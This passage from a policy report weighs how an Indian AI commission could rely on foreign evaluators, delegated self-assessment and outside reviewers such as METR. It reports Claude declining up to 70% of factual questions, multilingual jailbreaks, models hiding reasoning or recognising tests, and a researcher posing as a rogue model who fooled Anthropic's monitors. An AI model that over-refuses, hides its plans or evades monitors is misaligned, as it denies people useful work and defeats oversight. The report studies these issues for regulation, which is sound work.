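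SEBI lost the money because it had not shown that the facts Deloitte found amounted to a breach serious enough to justify the penalty, not because those facts were wrong. No contractor could have shown that for it. It's less clear whether SEBI would have done better by appointing the investigators itself. With its legal powers behind them, they might have proved collusion or ruled it out years earlier. Under the arrangement SEBI chose, people who believed the exchange was guilty had an obvious reason to distrust the result.

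### Relying on foreign approvals

Indian regulators also use the work of foreign governments, which costs them very little. The drug regulator can waive Indian trials for certain new medicines already on sale in the United States, Britain, Japan, Australia, Canada or the European Union. A 2024 order allows this for treatments for rare diseases, gene and cell therapies, drugs for pandemics or special defence purposes, and drugs that are a significant advance on existing treatment. The maker normally has to run a trial in India after the drug goes on sale there. The regulator is not supposed to grant a waiver if Indian patients are likely to process the drug differently.

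India's aviation regulator, the DGCA, looks at the file for a new Boeing or Airbus and accepts the design approval issued by the maker's home regulator, without repeating the test programme. It accepted the Boeing 737 MAX this way, although the US regulator had let Boeing's own employees do much of the checking. After the model's second fatal crash, in March 2019, the DGCA grounded it a day before the US regulator did. It did not let Indian airlines fly it again until August 2021, nine months after the US regulator had cleared it. The DGCA could not have found the fault in the original design, but it could read accident reports and reach its own decision.

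An Indian commission that accepted a British evaluation of an AI model would benefit from the work of more than 100 technical staff who have tested many frontier models before their release. It would also gain from access that developers have given the British government but might refuse India. Some tests draw on classified knowledge of weapons, and India would probably struggle for years to reproduce them.

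But an AI evaluation differs from a drug approval. American drug regulators decide whether a medicine is safe and effective enough to sell, and they publish long reviews of the evidence, which Indian experts can read. The UK AI Security Institute looks for particular dangers in the time it has, but doesn't approve models. Often the public sees only a few paragraphs about its findings in the developer's own system card. If India treated these paragraphs as an approval, it would be relying on a judgement the institute never made. American AI evaluations would be even harder to use, because the US center stopped publishing its assessments in June 2026.

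Foreign evaluators also focus on their own countries' concerns. In 2023, researchers at Brown University got past GPT-4's safeguards by translating harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Developers have improved since then, but someone still has to check whether a model that refuses a request in English also refuses it in Bhojpuri. India also has its own systems to protect, including its identity database and its instant payments network, and a British team has little reason to test a model against either.

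The model on sale in India may also differ from the one the British tested. Developers change a model's safeguards and instructions after release, sometimes within days, whereas a drug approved in Britain is chemically the same in India. An Indian commission would need the developer to confirm which version each evaluator had tested and what had changed since. It could run its own tests where the results depend on language or local systems. For weapons, it could sensibly accept the British results if the institute shared its methods and failures in confidence, as well as its conclusions. The institute would need the developers' permission to share much of this, because they give it access voluntarily. India might get that permission by making it a condition of selling the model there.

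### The assessors available now

The non-governmental organisations that assess frontier models are small, and few are entirely free of ties to developers. METR, a Californian nonprofit with tens of staff, is probably the best known. Its founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. It is funded mainly by donations and has not taken payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free use of their models. Apollo Research, a London organisation of similar size, has relied on grants and commercial work. SecureBio, another American nonprofit, specialises in biological risks.

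Others are ordinary businesses. Irregular, an Israeli security company that tests models' hacking abilities for OpenAI and Anthropic, raised $80 million from investors in 2025. Faculty, which Anthropic chose as its first embedded evaluator, has the advantage of size because it belongs to Accenture. But in December 2025 Accenture set up a business group with Anthropic to sell Claude to large companies, and planned to train about 30,000 of its own staff to use it. A harsh report by Faculty could embarrass its parent company's important partner.

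Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, list other ways an assessor can become dependent. It may get most of its income from one developer, or employ people who still own shares in their former employer and can't sell them yet. Donations avoid the first problem, but donors can lose interest.

METR doesn't depend on developers for money, but its independence is still limited because it needs their permission to see unreleased models and internal records. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, points out that companies currently grant this access at their own discretion, one release at a time, and under non-disclosure agreements. A developer that disliked a report could be less helpful next time. A commission with the legal power to send in assessors would remove this worry, but it would not increase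 the number of assessors, and the good ones are already busy.

### A common fund

Koivula and Tlaie want the leading AI companies to pay into a single fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimated this at $10 million to $50 million per company in 2025, roughly what a large American company pays its financial auditors. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, set the qualifications for assessors and rotate them between companies.

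At those rates, five companies would together provide $50 million to $250 million a year. Even the lower figure is five times the $10 million that the US government gives its own testing center. As in the Gujarat reform, an assessor could not win more work by pleasing the company it had just assessed. More people would become assessors with funding on this scale, and the Indian evidence suggests that the fee has to cover the real cost of the work.

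The proposal's weak point is who would control the fund at the start. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the developers' Frontier Model Forum bring the founding members together and supply the first money. An assessor then wouldn't depend on any single company but might still worry about offending all of them. Contributions would be voluntary unless a government made them compulsory, so companies could stop paying after a bad year or an unfavourable report. The proposal also leaves access to be arranged separately, so the fund could pay a team to examine an unreleased model but couldn't make the developer provide it.

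India could solve most of these problems by paying assessors from the statutory fee that funds its commission and letting the commission choose them. Unlike the fund, the commission would also have the power to refuse a model that an assessor had not been able to examine.

### Hassabis's standards body

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that the United States set up a larger organisation, a standards body for frontier AI modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. Brokers pay for it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it.

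The companies would provide most of the body's money, and its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Any model that did well enough on a set of benchmarks would count as frontier-class, wherever it came from. Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. The body would test for hacking and biological dangers, attempts to get around safeguards, and signs of deception. It would begin with tests developed in consultation with the companies, and later write its own and keep them secret from developers. Once the process had proved effective, the US government would require frontier models to pass before they could be sold in the country.

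Hassabis wanted the body running before the end of 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed the idea, Peers reported in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, preferred a federal agency that could block a release from the agency's first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

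The best argument for the body is that it could pay higher salaries than any government would. It could also buy enough computing power for large-scale tests, and rewrite those tests every few months without waiting for Congress. If every leading developer joined, its staff would see more unreleased models than anyone else, and could notice when one company's results looked odd compared with the others'.

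Nguyen and colleagues worry about who would pay, and compare the proposal to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid the agencies that rated their products. FINRA tries to limit this conflict of interest by having more public than industry members on its board, but critics say the public members can develop conflicts of their own. FINRA does punish brokers despite its industry funding, but its record on large frauds is weaker. An internal review in 2009 found that its examiners had missed chances to catch Allen Stanford's multi-billion-dollar fraud.

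AI also has far fewer firms than stockbroking. FINRA oversees more than 3,000 brokerages, so it can expel one and lose little of its fee income. The AI body would depend on perhaps five or six companies. If one of them threatened to leave during the voluntary phase, the body would risk losing a fifth of its budget and its access to one of the most important developers. Hassabis's plan to start with voluntary participation therefore leaves the body weakest when it has the least reputation to protect it.

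Nguyen and colleagues would have companies fund shared testing tools, while only money from outside the industry would fund the definitions of "safe" and "tested". Public-interest institutions would run the evaluations. Each company would sign a single multi-year agreement covering both its payments and access to its models, including unreleased internal ones, so that it could not quietly withdraw either. This is a better design than Hassabis's, though it needs public money or donations to fund the definitions, which companies would most like to influence.

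The drawback for India is that the body would be American. Hassabis hopes it would lead to shared international standards, but the body's legal force would come from access to the US market, and its more sensitive findings would probably go to US agencies. Nguyen and colleagues suggest reserving seats for allied governments, and name Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo as the places the body would have to win over. India could ask for a seat too. Without one, it would see a pass mark but not the evidence behind it, as with American evaluations now.

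### What the commission has to do itself

Donald Kettl, a scholar of public administration, argued in the 1990s that a government needs to be a "smart buyer" to hire contractors well. It has to know what it wants, who can supply it and whether it got what it paid for. An AI commission that hires outside assessors needs enough expertise of its own to make the same three judgements.

The commission has to write the question that outside assessors answer, and it should be one that two teams could answer separately and compare. An example is "Can someone with a biology degree and this model finish these six laboratory steps faster than someone with a search engine?" A question like "Is this model safe?" is useless to assessors, who will end up answering whatever the developer suggests. The commission should also pre-register the result that would count as failure.

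The commission has to choose the assessor and make sure the assessor answers to it. The contract should give the commission every draft and every result, including those from tests that didn't work, and let it decide what to publish. The developer could object to an assessor on security grounds, but the commission would judge the objection. If the commission instead advised a developer to hire an assessor, it would repeat SEBI's arrangement with the exchange.

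The commission has to understand an outside report well enough to act on it. For a claim about biological weapons, this takes a biologist who has designed experiments and a lawyer who can connect the finding to one of the commission's powers. Some of the biologist's knowledge comes only from practice, so the commission's staff should run a few evaluations of their own each year, even if contractors could do them better.

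Finally, the commission has to pay a second team to repeat some of the work. If five moderately thorough audits cost about $5 million a year, repeating a fifth of the work, as the engineers did in Gujarat, would add roughly $1 million. Indian universities could do much of this. The Indian Institutes of Technology have many people who can rerun a hacking test or check a safeguard in Tamil, and most of them have never worked for a frontier developer. They couldn't repeat the weapons exercises, which require security clearance and a suitable laboratory. For those, the commission would need its own specialists or help from a government like Britain's.

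## Letting the developer assess itself

A commission short of outside assessors could use the developer's own staff, who know the model best. Many regulators do something similar through delegated assessment, in which the regulated firm carries out part of the official checking. Company employees run the tests and sign the forms, but the regulator chooses which jobs to hand over, can take them back, and remains responsible for the result. In self-regulation, no regulator oversees the firm's checks. Anthropic's judgement of how much a model helps weapons builders is mostly self-regulation, because outside Europe no government is required to approve it or able to send it back.

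Regulators delegate because the firm has the skill and the data. An engineer who has spent three years on a plane's flight controls understands them better than a visiting official could, and the firm already pays her. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has relied on manufacturers' employees for more than fifty years, and aviation authorities in other countries do the same. In 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft.

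### The Boeing 737 MAX

In 2005 the FAA created a scheme that let a whole company act for the agency. Boeing chose and managed about 1,500 employees, called authorised representatives, who checked its designs against FAA rules. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, is the most detailed account of how this went wrong. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, but many of the figures come from an international panel that the FAA commissioned. According to the panel, the FAA office overseeing Boeing had 45 staff, or one for every 33 representatives. Only 24 were engineers, and six of those were senior. The office couldn't keep up, even though it was nearly as large as a minimal AI commission and had only one company to oversee.

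The FAA meant to delegate only well-understood or low-risk work and to keep anything new or safety-critical for itself. In 2013 it delegated to Boeing 28 of the 87 tasks involved in certifying the 737 MAX. By November 2016, four months before the FAA approved the plane, Boeing had 79 of 91.

The plane had new software, MCAS, that pushed the nose down in certain conditions to compensate for the effect of larger engines. It relied on only one of the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wing meets the air. In October 2018 a sensor on a Lion Air flight gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than twenty times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea. A false reading also set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight that crashed the following March. All 346 people on the two flights died.

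Boeing's representatives knew several things about MCAS that should have alarmed the FAA:

- In 2013 one of them agreed to a plan to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. Boeing feared that calling it a new function would mean more certification work and pilot training.
- In an early simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Several representatives knew about the test between 2015 and 2018, and none told the FAA.
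- In 2016 a representative questioned whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly. Boeing made minor adjustments but decided that there was "No real requirement violation". The FAA never heard about the concern.

No rule required the representatives to pass any of this on. They also had less contact with the FAA than the company engineers who worked for it under the older system, each of whom had a contact at the agency. Boeing's managers now stood between the representatives and the FAA's specialists. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the representatives who replied reported undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

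This complicates the case against delegation, because Boeing's own representatives had noticed the repeated activation, and one had asked what a faulty sensor would do to MCAS, two years before the first crash. An FAA office with two technical staff for each of Boeing's aircraft programmes would probably not have found these problems alone. But Boeing decided what the FAA would be told about them.

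The FAA also had problems unrelated to delegation. Its managers sometimes overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour, for example over a rudder cable on the 737 MAX. One FAA employee compared meetings with Boeing to "a knife fight with Nerf weapons". Taking back every task delegated to Boeing would not have helped much if the managers had then ignored the results.

### What changed after the crashes

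In December 2020, Congress made it unlawful for a manufacturer to put undue pressure on employees who act for the FAA, or to give them work unrelated to certification (Elias 2021, *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*). The FAA now has to approve each new representative itself and appoint advisers who deal with them directly. Supervisors who interfere can face fines. The law also has a section on disclosing safety-critical information, which the FAA had most obviously lacked.

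Before the crashes, Boeing had paid little for concealing problems. In 2015 it paid $12 million to settle 13 FAA enforcement cases, most of them about failing to fix known problems or reporting them late. Its gross profits over roughly the previous five years were more than $80 billion. After the crashes, in January 2021, it agreed to pay over $2.5 billion, mostly to airlines, to settle a criminal charge of deceiving the FAA about MCAS.

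The FAA had also taken back the final safety check on each finished plane, for the 737 MAX in 2019 and the 787 in 2022. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA did these checks in alternate weeks. According to *FAA will allow Boeing to resume certifying its planes are airworthy* (Funk, 2026), the FAA returned the job to Boeing in July 2026 after finding that company and government inspectors were reaching similar results.

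Alternating weeks is a clever way to test a delegate, but it's weaker than Gujarat's unannounced back-checks, because Boeing knew which weeks were its own and the FAA and Boeing inspected different planes. For the design of the smaller MAX-7, the FAA went back to its original principle. The FAA (2026) says it did much of the work on flight controls and other critical systems itself or reviewed it directly. It approved the plane in August 2026, after almost a decade.

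### Banks that measure their own risk

Some banks assess the risk of their own lending, and they benefit financially when their estimates are low. A bank has to fund part of its lending with shareholders' money, known as capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers default. Regulators used to set the amount with fixed weights for broad types of loan. Under the Basel II agreement of 2004, a bank with an approved model could instead estimate each borrower's chance of default and enter it into a formula. A lower estimate reduced the capital required, so the bank could lend more with the same shareholders' money.

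Suppose a bank lends €100 million to companies for two and a half years and would lose 45% of the money owed by any that defaulted. If it estimates that each company has a 1% chance of defaulting in a year, the formula requires about €7.4 million of capital. If it estimates 2%, it needs about €9.2 million. A bank that estimates 1% when the true chance is 2% is therefore required to hold about a fifth less capital than it should.

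*The Limits of Model‐Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) compared loans that German banks had moved to model-based regulation with loans still under the old system. An earlier version of the study found that the banks' own estimates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below the actual default rates. The banks that gained most from underreporting did more of it. The banks also charged higher interest on the loans they had rated as safer, which suggests that they knew about the extra risk and left it out of the estimates they gave the regulator.

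The financial crisis doesn't seem to explain why the models underestimated defaults. *Risk weights, lending, and financial stability*, a related paper, reports no such error in the estimates for loans under the old system, although the crisis hit those borrowers too. The fixed weights also had a flaw, since they required as much capital for a loan to a shaky company as for one to a sound company, and the models did make banks' lending respond more to estimated risk. The problem was that banks used the same estimate for business decisions and regulatory reports, and only the reports gave them a reason to keep it low.

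Regulators have since limited banks' own risk models in two ways. The first was a review that took a lot of staff. From 2016, the European Central Bank carried out about 200 investigations at 65 banks, found more than 5,000 shortcomings, and made the banks add roughly €275 billion to their reported risk. The second is a floor, agreed in 2017, that stops a bank's own models from bringing its total measured risk below 72.5% of what the standard method would give. The EU began phasing in the floor last year.

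A small AI commission could never afford the first approach, but it could copy the second. It could require minimum safeguards for any model above a certain level of general ability, however reassuring the developer's own tests were. The developer could earn lighter treatment with good evidence, but not below that minimum. This would limit the damage from a false safety claim even if nobody discovered it was false.

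Regulators can also check banks' trading models with little effort and without understanding how they work. A bank predicts a daily loss that it should exceed on only one day in a hundred, and supervisors count how often it does so over 250 trading days. A good model should miss two or three times. Five misses raise the bank's capital requirement, and after ten, supervisors presume that the model is wrong.

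This works because markets produce a new result every day. AI catastrophes don't happen often enough to check predictions this way, but a developer could predict more frequent events, such as how many serious jailbreaks outsiders will find in a quarter. If outsiders kept finding three times as many as predicted, the commission could stop trusting the developer's other estimates without knowing why the predictions were wrong.

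### The Reserve Bank of India's 2026 measures

India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), keeps its banks on the standard method for credit risk, but in 2026 it asked them to assess their own defences against AI. It did so after the arrival of Anthropic's Mythos models, whose hacking ability worried bank supervisors around the world. In early June the RBI gave banks and other regulated firms until the end of the month to submit a gap assessment, which compares a firm's existing defences with those it needs. Each firm's board had to approve it, as Nadkarni notes. The RBI also wanted firms to test their systems with simulated attacks that used AI (Anshu, 2026, *RBI AI cybersecurity guidelines*).

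This is delegated assessment, because the RBI licenses the banks and can inspect them afterwards. Making the board sign was sensible, since directors can't later blame a junior engineer for the answer. But the banks had only about three weeks. Probably few of them had access to Mythos, so most had to estimate the threat from public accounts. They knew their own defences well, but what they knew about the model came mainly from its developer.

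On 24 June the RBI also published draft guidance on model risk, the danger that a firm relies on an inaccurate model or misuses a model. It covers AI systems and models bought from other companies, so a bank couldn't excuse a bad lending decision by blaming its supplier. Any bank using a frontier model would need evidence about it, probably from the developer. An Indian AI commission could help by judging that evidence once for everybody.

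The RBI's pressure seems to have affected staffing. By November financial firms were competing to hire security chiefs in a market short of skilled people, according to Business Standard's *AI risks, Reserve Bank of India nudge spur a cybersecurity talent rush* (2026). A benefit of delegation is that firms have to employ somebody who can do the assessment, but this could also make hiring harder for a commission that wants the same people.

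### How AI developers test themselves

At most frontier developers, internal teams first test whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability and then judge whether the safeguards are good enough. The Frontier Model Forum holds that outside assessments can complement this process but not replace it. Sometimes developers bring in outsiders only because their own teams lack people or expertise, in which case the outsiders act more like contractors than an independent check on the developer.

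Developers also write their own thresholds. Since April 2025, OpenAI has reserved the right to adjust its safety requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any adjustment publicly and to make one only after checking that the overall risk would not meaningfully increase, but OpenAI would do the checking. Boeing decided that repeated activation broke no requirement, but it had not written that requirement itself, whereas an AI developer can change its own requirements so that its system meets them.

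In Europe, the arrangement is becoming more like delegated assessment. Developers still do most of the testing, but the AI Office has legal powers to check it. An Indian commission with similar powers could oversee the testing that developers already do, without having to create its own system.

### When rivals test each other

Competitors have the skill to test frontier models and don't depend on the developer for their income. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, with some outer safeguards relaxed, and published the results that August.

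Each company found flaws in the other's models. Anthropic reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude to help with simulated misuse, including drug synthesis and planning terrorist attacks, though it judged OpenAI's o3 at least as well behaved as its own models. OpenAI found that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of questions in one test of factual accuracy, which kept their errors down but made them much less useful. Claude also did worse than OpenAI's reasoning models at resisting some jailbreaks.

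These results were more informative than a company's tests of its own models, because each company's models faced tests that the company hadn't designed around them. But the exchange covered models already on sale, so it could not have stopped their release, and by the time the results came out OpenAI had launched GPT-5. Neither company could inspect the other's training data or internal records. Each also knew its own models better, which makes comparisons between the two sets of scores unreliable.

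A company might also exaggerate a competitor's faults to win customers, or understate them because the competitor will test its models next. It can also lose access to the competitor's models. Shortly before the results appeared, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's commercial access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, though it said it would still allow safety testing. A commission could remove some of these problems by setting the questions, receiving both sets of results before either company saw the other's, and requiring every large developer to take part. But all the developers might still share a blind spot, or an interest in keeping the standard low.

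### Evaluators inside the company

The American SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could hear a disagreement before a manager had settled it, a role the FAA lacked at Boeing.

Leicht, who writes about AI policy, agrees that somebody should be at the company permanently. He imagines a few people who read its internal messages, look through its logs and can ask to speak to executives. He wants to watch the company as a whole because it makes many dangerous decisions, such as how to set up a training run, long before it has a product to test.

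But he would send independent organisations like METR, with government backing, instead of officials. He argues that the US government lacks the talent, that its departments are fighting over who controls AI policy, and that putting political officials inside private companies is dangerous in itself. He also thinks developers' staff trust outside evaluators and would stop talking if an intelligence officer joined the conversation.

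The trust Leicht values also makes capture likely. People who eat lunch with a safety team every day for two years will find it hard to write that the team has failed. Leicht accepts this and suggests rotating evaluators and having the government oversee them, so the government would still need some expertise. He is probably right that capture is a bigger danger while developers can choose whether to let evaluators in.

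Nuclear power offers some evidence that placing officials inside companies can work. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed its own inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s, and it rotates them after at most seven years. An Indian commission would have to make such a posting a condition of selling in India, or ask for reports from evaluators already inside the companies.

### When delegation works

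The strongest defence of delegation is the record of American aviation. From 2010 to 2018, US airlines had one passenger death in about 90 million flights, while manufacturers' employees did most of the certification work. No government could have hired enough engineers to replace them, and trying would have taken from the manufacturers the people who kept the planes safe. However, part of this record comes from older designs. The 787 and the 737 MAX both went through the 2005 delegation scheme, and regulators grounded both, the 787 after battery fires that killed nobody.

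Delegation seems to work best when the delegate answers to the regulator. Under the older American system, an engineer who made bad decisions on the FAA's behalf risked losing the status her livelihood depended on. A former Boeing engineer told the Seattle Times that the new scheme removed this check. An AI commission could approve a few named employees at each developer, give them direct access to its staff, and forbid the developer to dismiss them without the commission's consent. It should also require them to report any unfavourable result or unresolved disagreement, even if no rule has been broken. Boeing's representatives had no such duty, so they could keep quiet about the ten-second test.

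The regulator also has to repeat some of the work, and the penalty for hiding a result has to hurt the developer more than disclosing it would have. A $12 million fine was a minor expense for Boeing. Losing the right to test its own models would be a more serious threat to an AI developer, since every later release would have to wait for someone else to test it. The FAA imposed a similar penalty on Boeing, which took about seven years to regain the right to sign off every 737 MAX itself.

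The FAA's original condition, that a regulator should delegate only what it understands well, is the hardest to meet for AI. The routine parts of a safety claim would meet it. A developer can check whether a new version still refuses requests that the last one refused, or whether its filters ran without interruption, and a commission can repeat a sample of these checks with little effort. But the claims that matter most, about weapons, hidden goals and AI that speeds up its own development, are all new, and there is no agreed way to test them. Under the FAA's rule, the commission would have to assess those claims itself, even though they are the ones where it most needs the developer's help.

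## What outside reviewers have found at AI companies

Small outside teams have already tried to check claims about hidden goals and about AI that speeds up its own development. METR, a California nonprofit, has done the most of this work. Since October 2025 it has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, studied the AI agents used inside four companies, and spent eleven weeks measuring how fast Anthropic's models are improving. The UK AI Security Institute has tested models from several developers, and had to investigate one of its own tests after a model attacked a real software project. The companies gave these reviewers access voluntarily.

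### The Opus 4 review

In 2025 Anthropic argued that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage, such as poisoning the training data of a later model. Its main reasons were that Opus 4 was unreliable at long and complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and probably had no stable dangerous goals.

METR examined the argument in Anthropic's sabotage risk report for about ten weeks. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), a small team read the unredacted report, a draft critique by Anthropic's own stress-testing team, and samples of data from earlier tests. METR's team could question Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel and talk to Apollo Research, which had tested an early version of Opus 4.

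METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm or deny, as it had done with OpenAI for GPT-5. One was that nobody had trained the model to hide a dangerous ability. Another concerned the chain of thought, the notes a model writes to itself before it answers. Companies monitor these notes for signs of bad intentions. If training punishes a model for writing down a bad plan, it may learn to keep the plan without writing it down.

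Anthropic first told METR that it had put a negligible amount of this kind of pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The first answer seems to have been a mistake, but METR would have had trouble telling it from a lie.

METR got permission to check Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, and Anthropic asked its staff for volunteers. By publication METR had completed one interview, which turned up no substantial inconsistencies. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimate of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models, although it used that estimate in judging what the model could do. METR acknowledged that its methods would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review.

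METR agreed that the risk was very low. It disagreed with Anthropic mainly about whether Opus 4 could reason towards a bad goal "instinctively", without writing anything down. It also thought Anthropic was too confident that the model hadn't recognised when it was being tested. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of them.

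Anthropic redacted small parts of the public report, such as how it filters training data, and METR judged the redactions reasonable. Of the redacted material, only the computing estimate and some details about Opus 4.1 mattered to METR's conclusions. Anthropic could also review METR's text before publication but changed nothing.

### A conclusion without enough evidence

In early 2026, METR reviewed two of Anthropic's arguments about a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. One was another sabotage report, which METR read without redactions, according to its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. It had also noticed some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and suspected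 there was more.

The other argument was that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported this conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff about how they used the model. METR thought the survey had too few respondents and too few answer options, and METR's earlier research had shown that people answer such questions poorly. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's broader objection was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI might speed up research a great deal before it could do the whole job.

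METR still accepted the conclusion because it had tested the model itself and nobody had publicly reported Opus 4.6 automating any important field. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. METR's use of other information is evidence against the sceptics' premise that an evaluator learns only what the developer tells it. Anthropic prepared corrections, and METR published reviews of both versions so that readers could see what the company had originally written.

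Anthropic kept some of the evidence private, including its internal tests of research ability and its monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR saw part of this evidence through other projects. METR noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it had not judged whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out.

### Agents inside four companies

METR chose its own question for its next project instead of checking a company's argument. From mid-February to mid-March 2026, it studied whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw chain of thought, and shared private information about how it used and monitored its agents.

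METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that AI agents at these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them hard to stop. METR expected this to change substantially within months.

A METR researcher, acting in place of a rogue model, spent three weeks inside Anthropic attacking its monitoring system, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes, as they read a model's. METR therefore thought the same attack would be very hard for current models. That conclusion holds only while models write their plans down, and Anthropic's first answer about Opus 4 was wrong on almost exactly this point.

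The companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on earlier agreements, but METR acknowledged making concessions. Companies could redact or anonymise information about themselves, and METR mentioned this only when it thought the redaction mattered a lot. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it could not solidly defend and did not need for the main conclusion. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR explained that its work depends on good relationships with developers, and that this affected its judgement calls.

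Any company could also have left the study partway through without outsiders finding out. In Grossman's and Milgrom's models, buyers assume the worst about a seller who stays silent, but here outsiders could not have known which company to suspect.

### How fast Anthropic is moving

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research significantly, but put the gain at less than the doubling that would meet its threshold. METR had access to the private version, in which Anthropic was less certain. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below a twofold speed-up. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that a speed-up above two was plausible.

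METR used the private figures to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one of the company's main indicators. It thought readers would have learned more from being told the figure was about two than from being assured it was below two. The published sentence may well have been true, but readers couldn't tell from it how close the figure was to two.

METR then made its own estimate of how fast Anthropic is improving its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewing internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and AI use. That is roughly half a person-year of work to assess a company with thousands of employees.

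METR relied mainly on an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number, and compared the index's growth since October 2025 with its growth over the previous year and a half.

| What METR estimated | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other reasonable ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
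| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR gave two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Taken literally, its main estimate of a 1.9-times acceleration would then put the speed-up due to AI alone at about 1.7 times, because 80% of the extra 0.9 is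 about 0.7. That is below two, but too close to be confident about which side of two Anthropic is on.

Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and thought Anthropic had crossed the line, though she described this as her own reading (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. It said it was relying on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows this because the threshold covers expected speed-ups as well as observed ones. In its card for Mythos 5.2 that month, Anthropic placed the model itself below the threshold, which is compatible with the filing. The timing does not show that METR's work caused the change, since Anthropic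 had the same data and more, and had already considered a doubling plausible in a private August report.

### What the redactions removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the November assessment, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether a finding depended on the redacted material. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) reports that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the confidential details could help its competitors speed up their AI R&D too.

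If AI that speeds up AI research is dangerous, then it would be bad to publish instructions for achieving it. This is a reasonable argument for redaction, and perhaps better than the usual one about trade secrets. But the same secrets are valuable to a company that is about to sell its shares, and outsiders can't tell which motive decided a particular redaction. The missing material included the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further acceleration, so readers know that METR saw no clear bottleneck but can't check its reasoning.

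METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, which is close to what Charnock and colleagues recommend. An informed outsider therefore has to trust METR about the redacted part, which is still better than trusting Anthropic. Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation, accepted the redactions as a condition of it, and wanted Congress to subpoena the full version. A public body with that power could read the evidence without publishing it.

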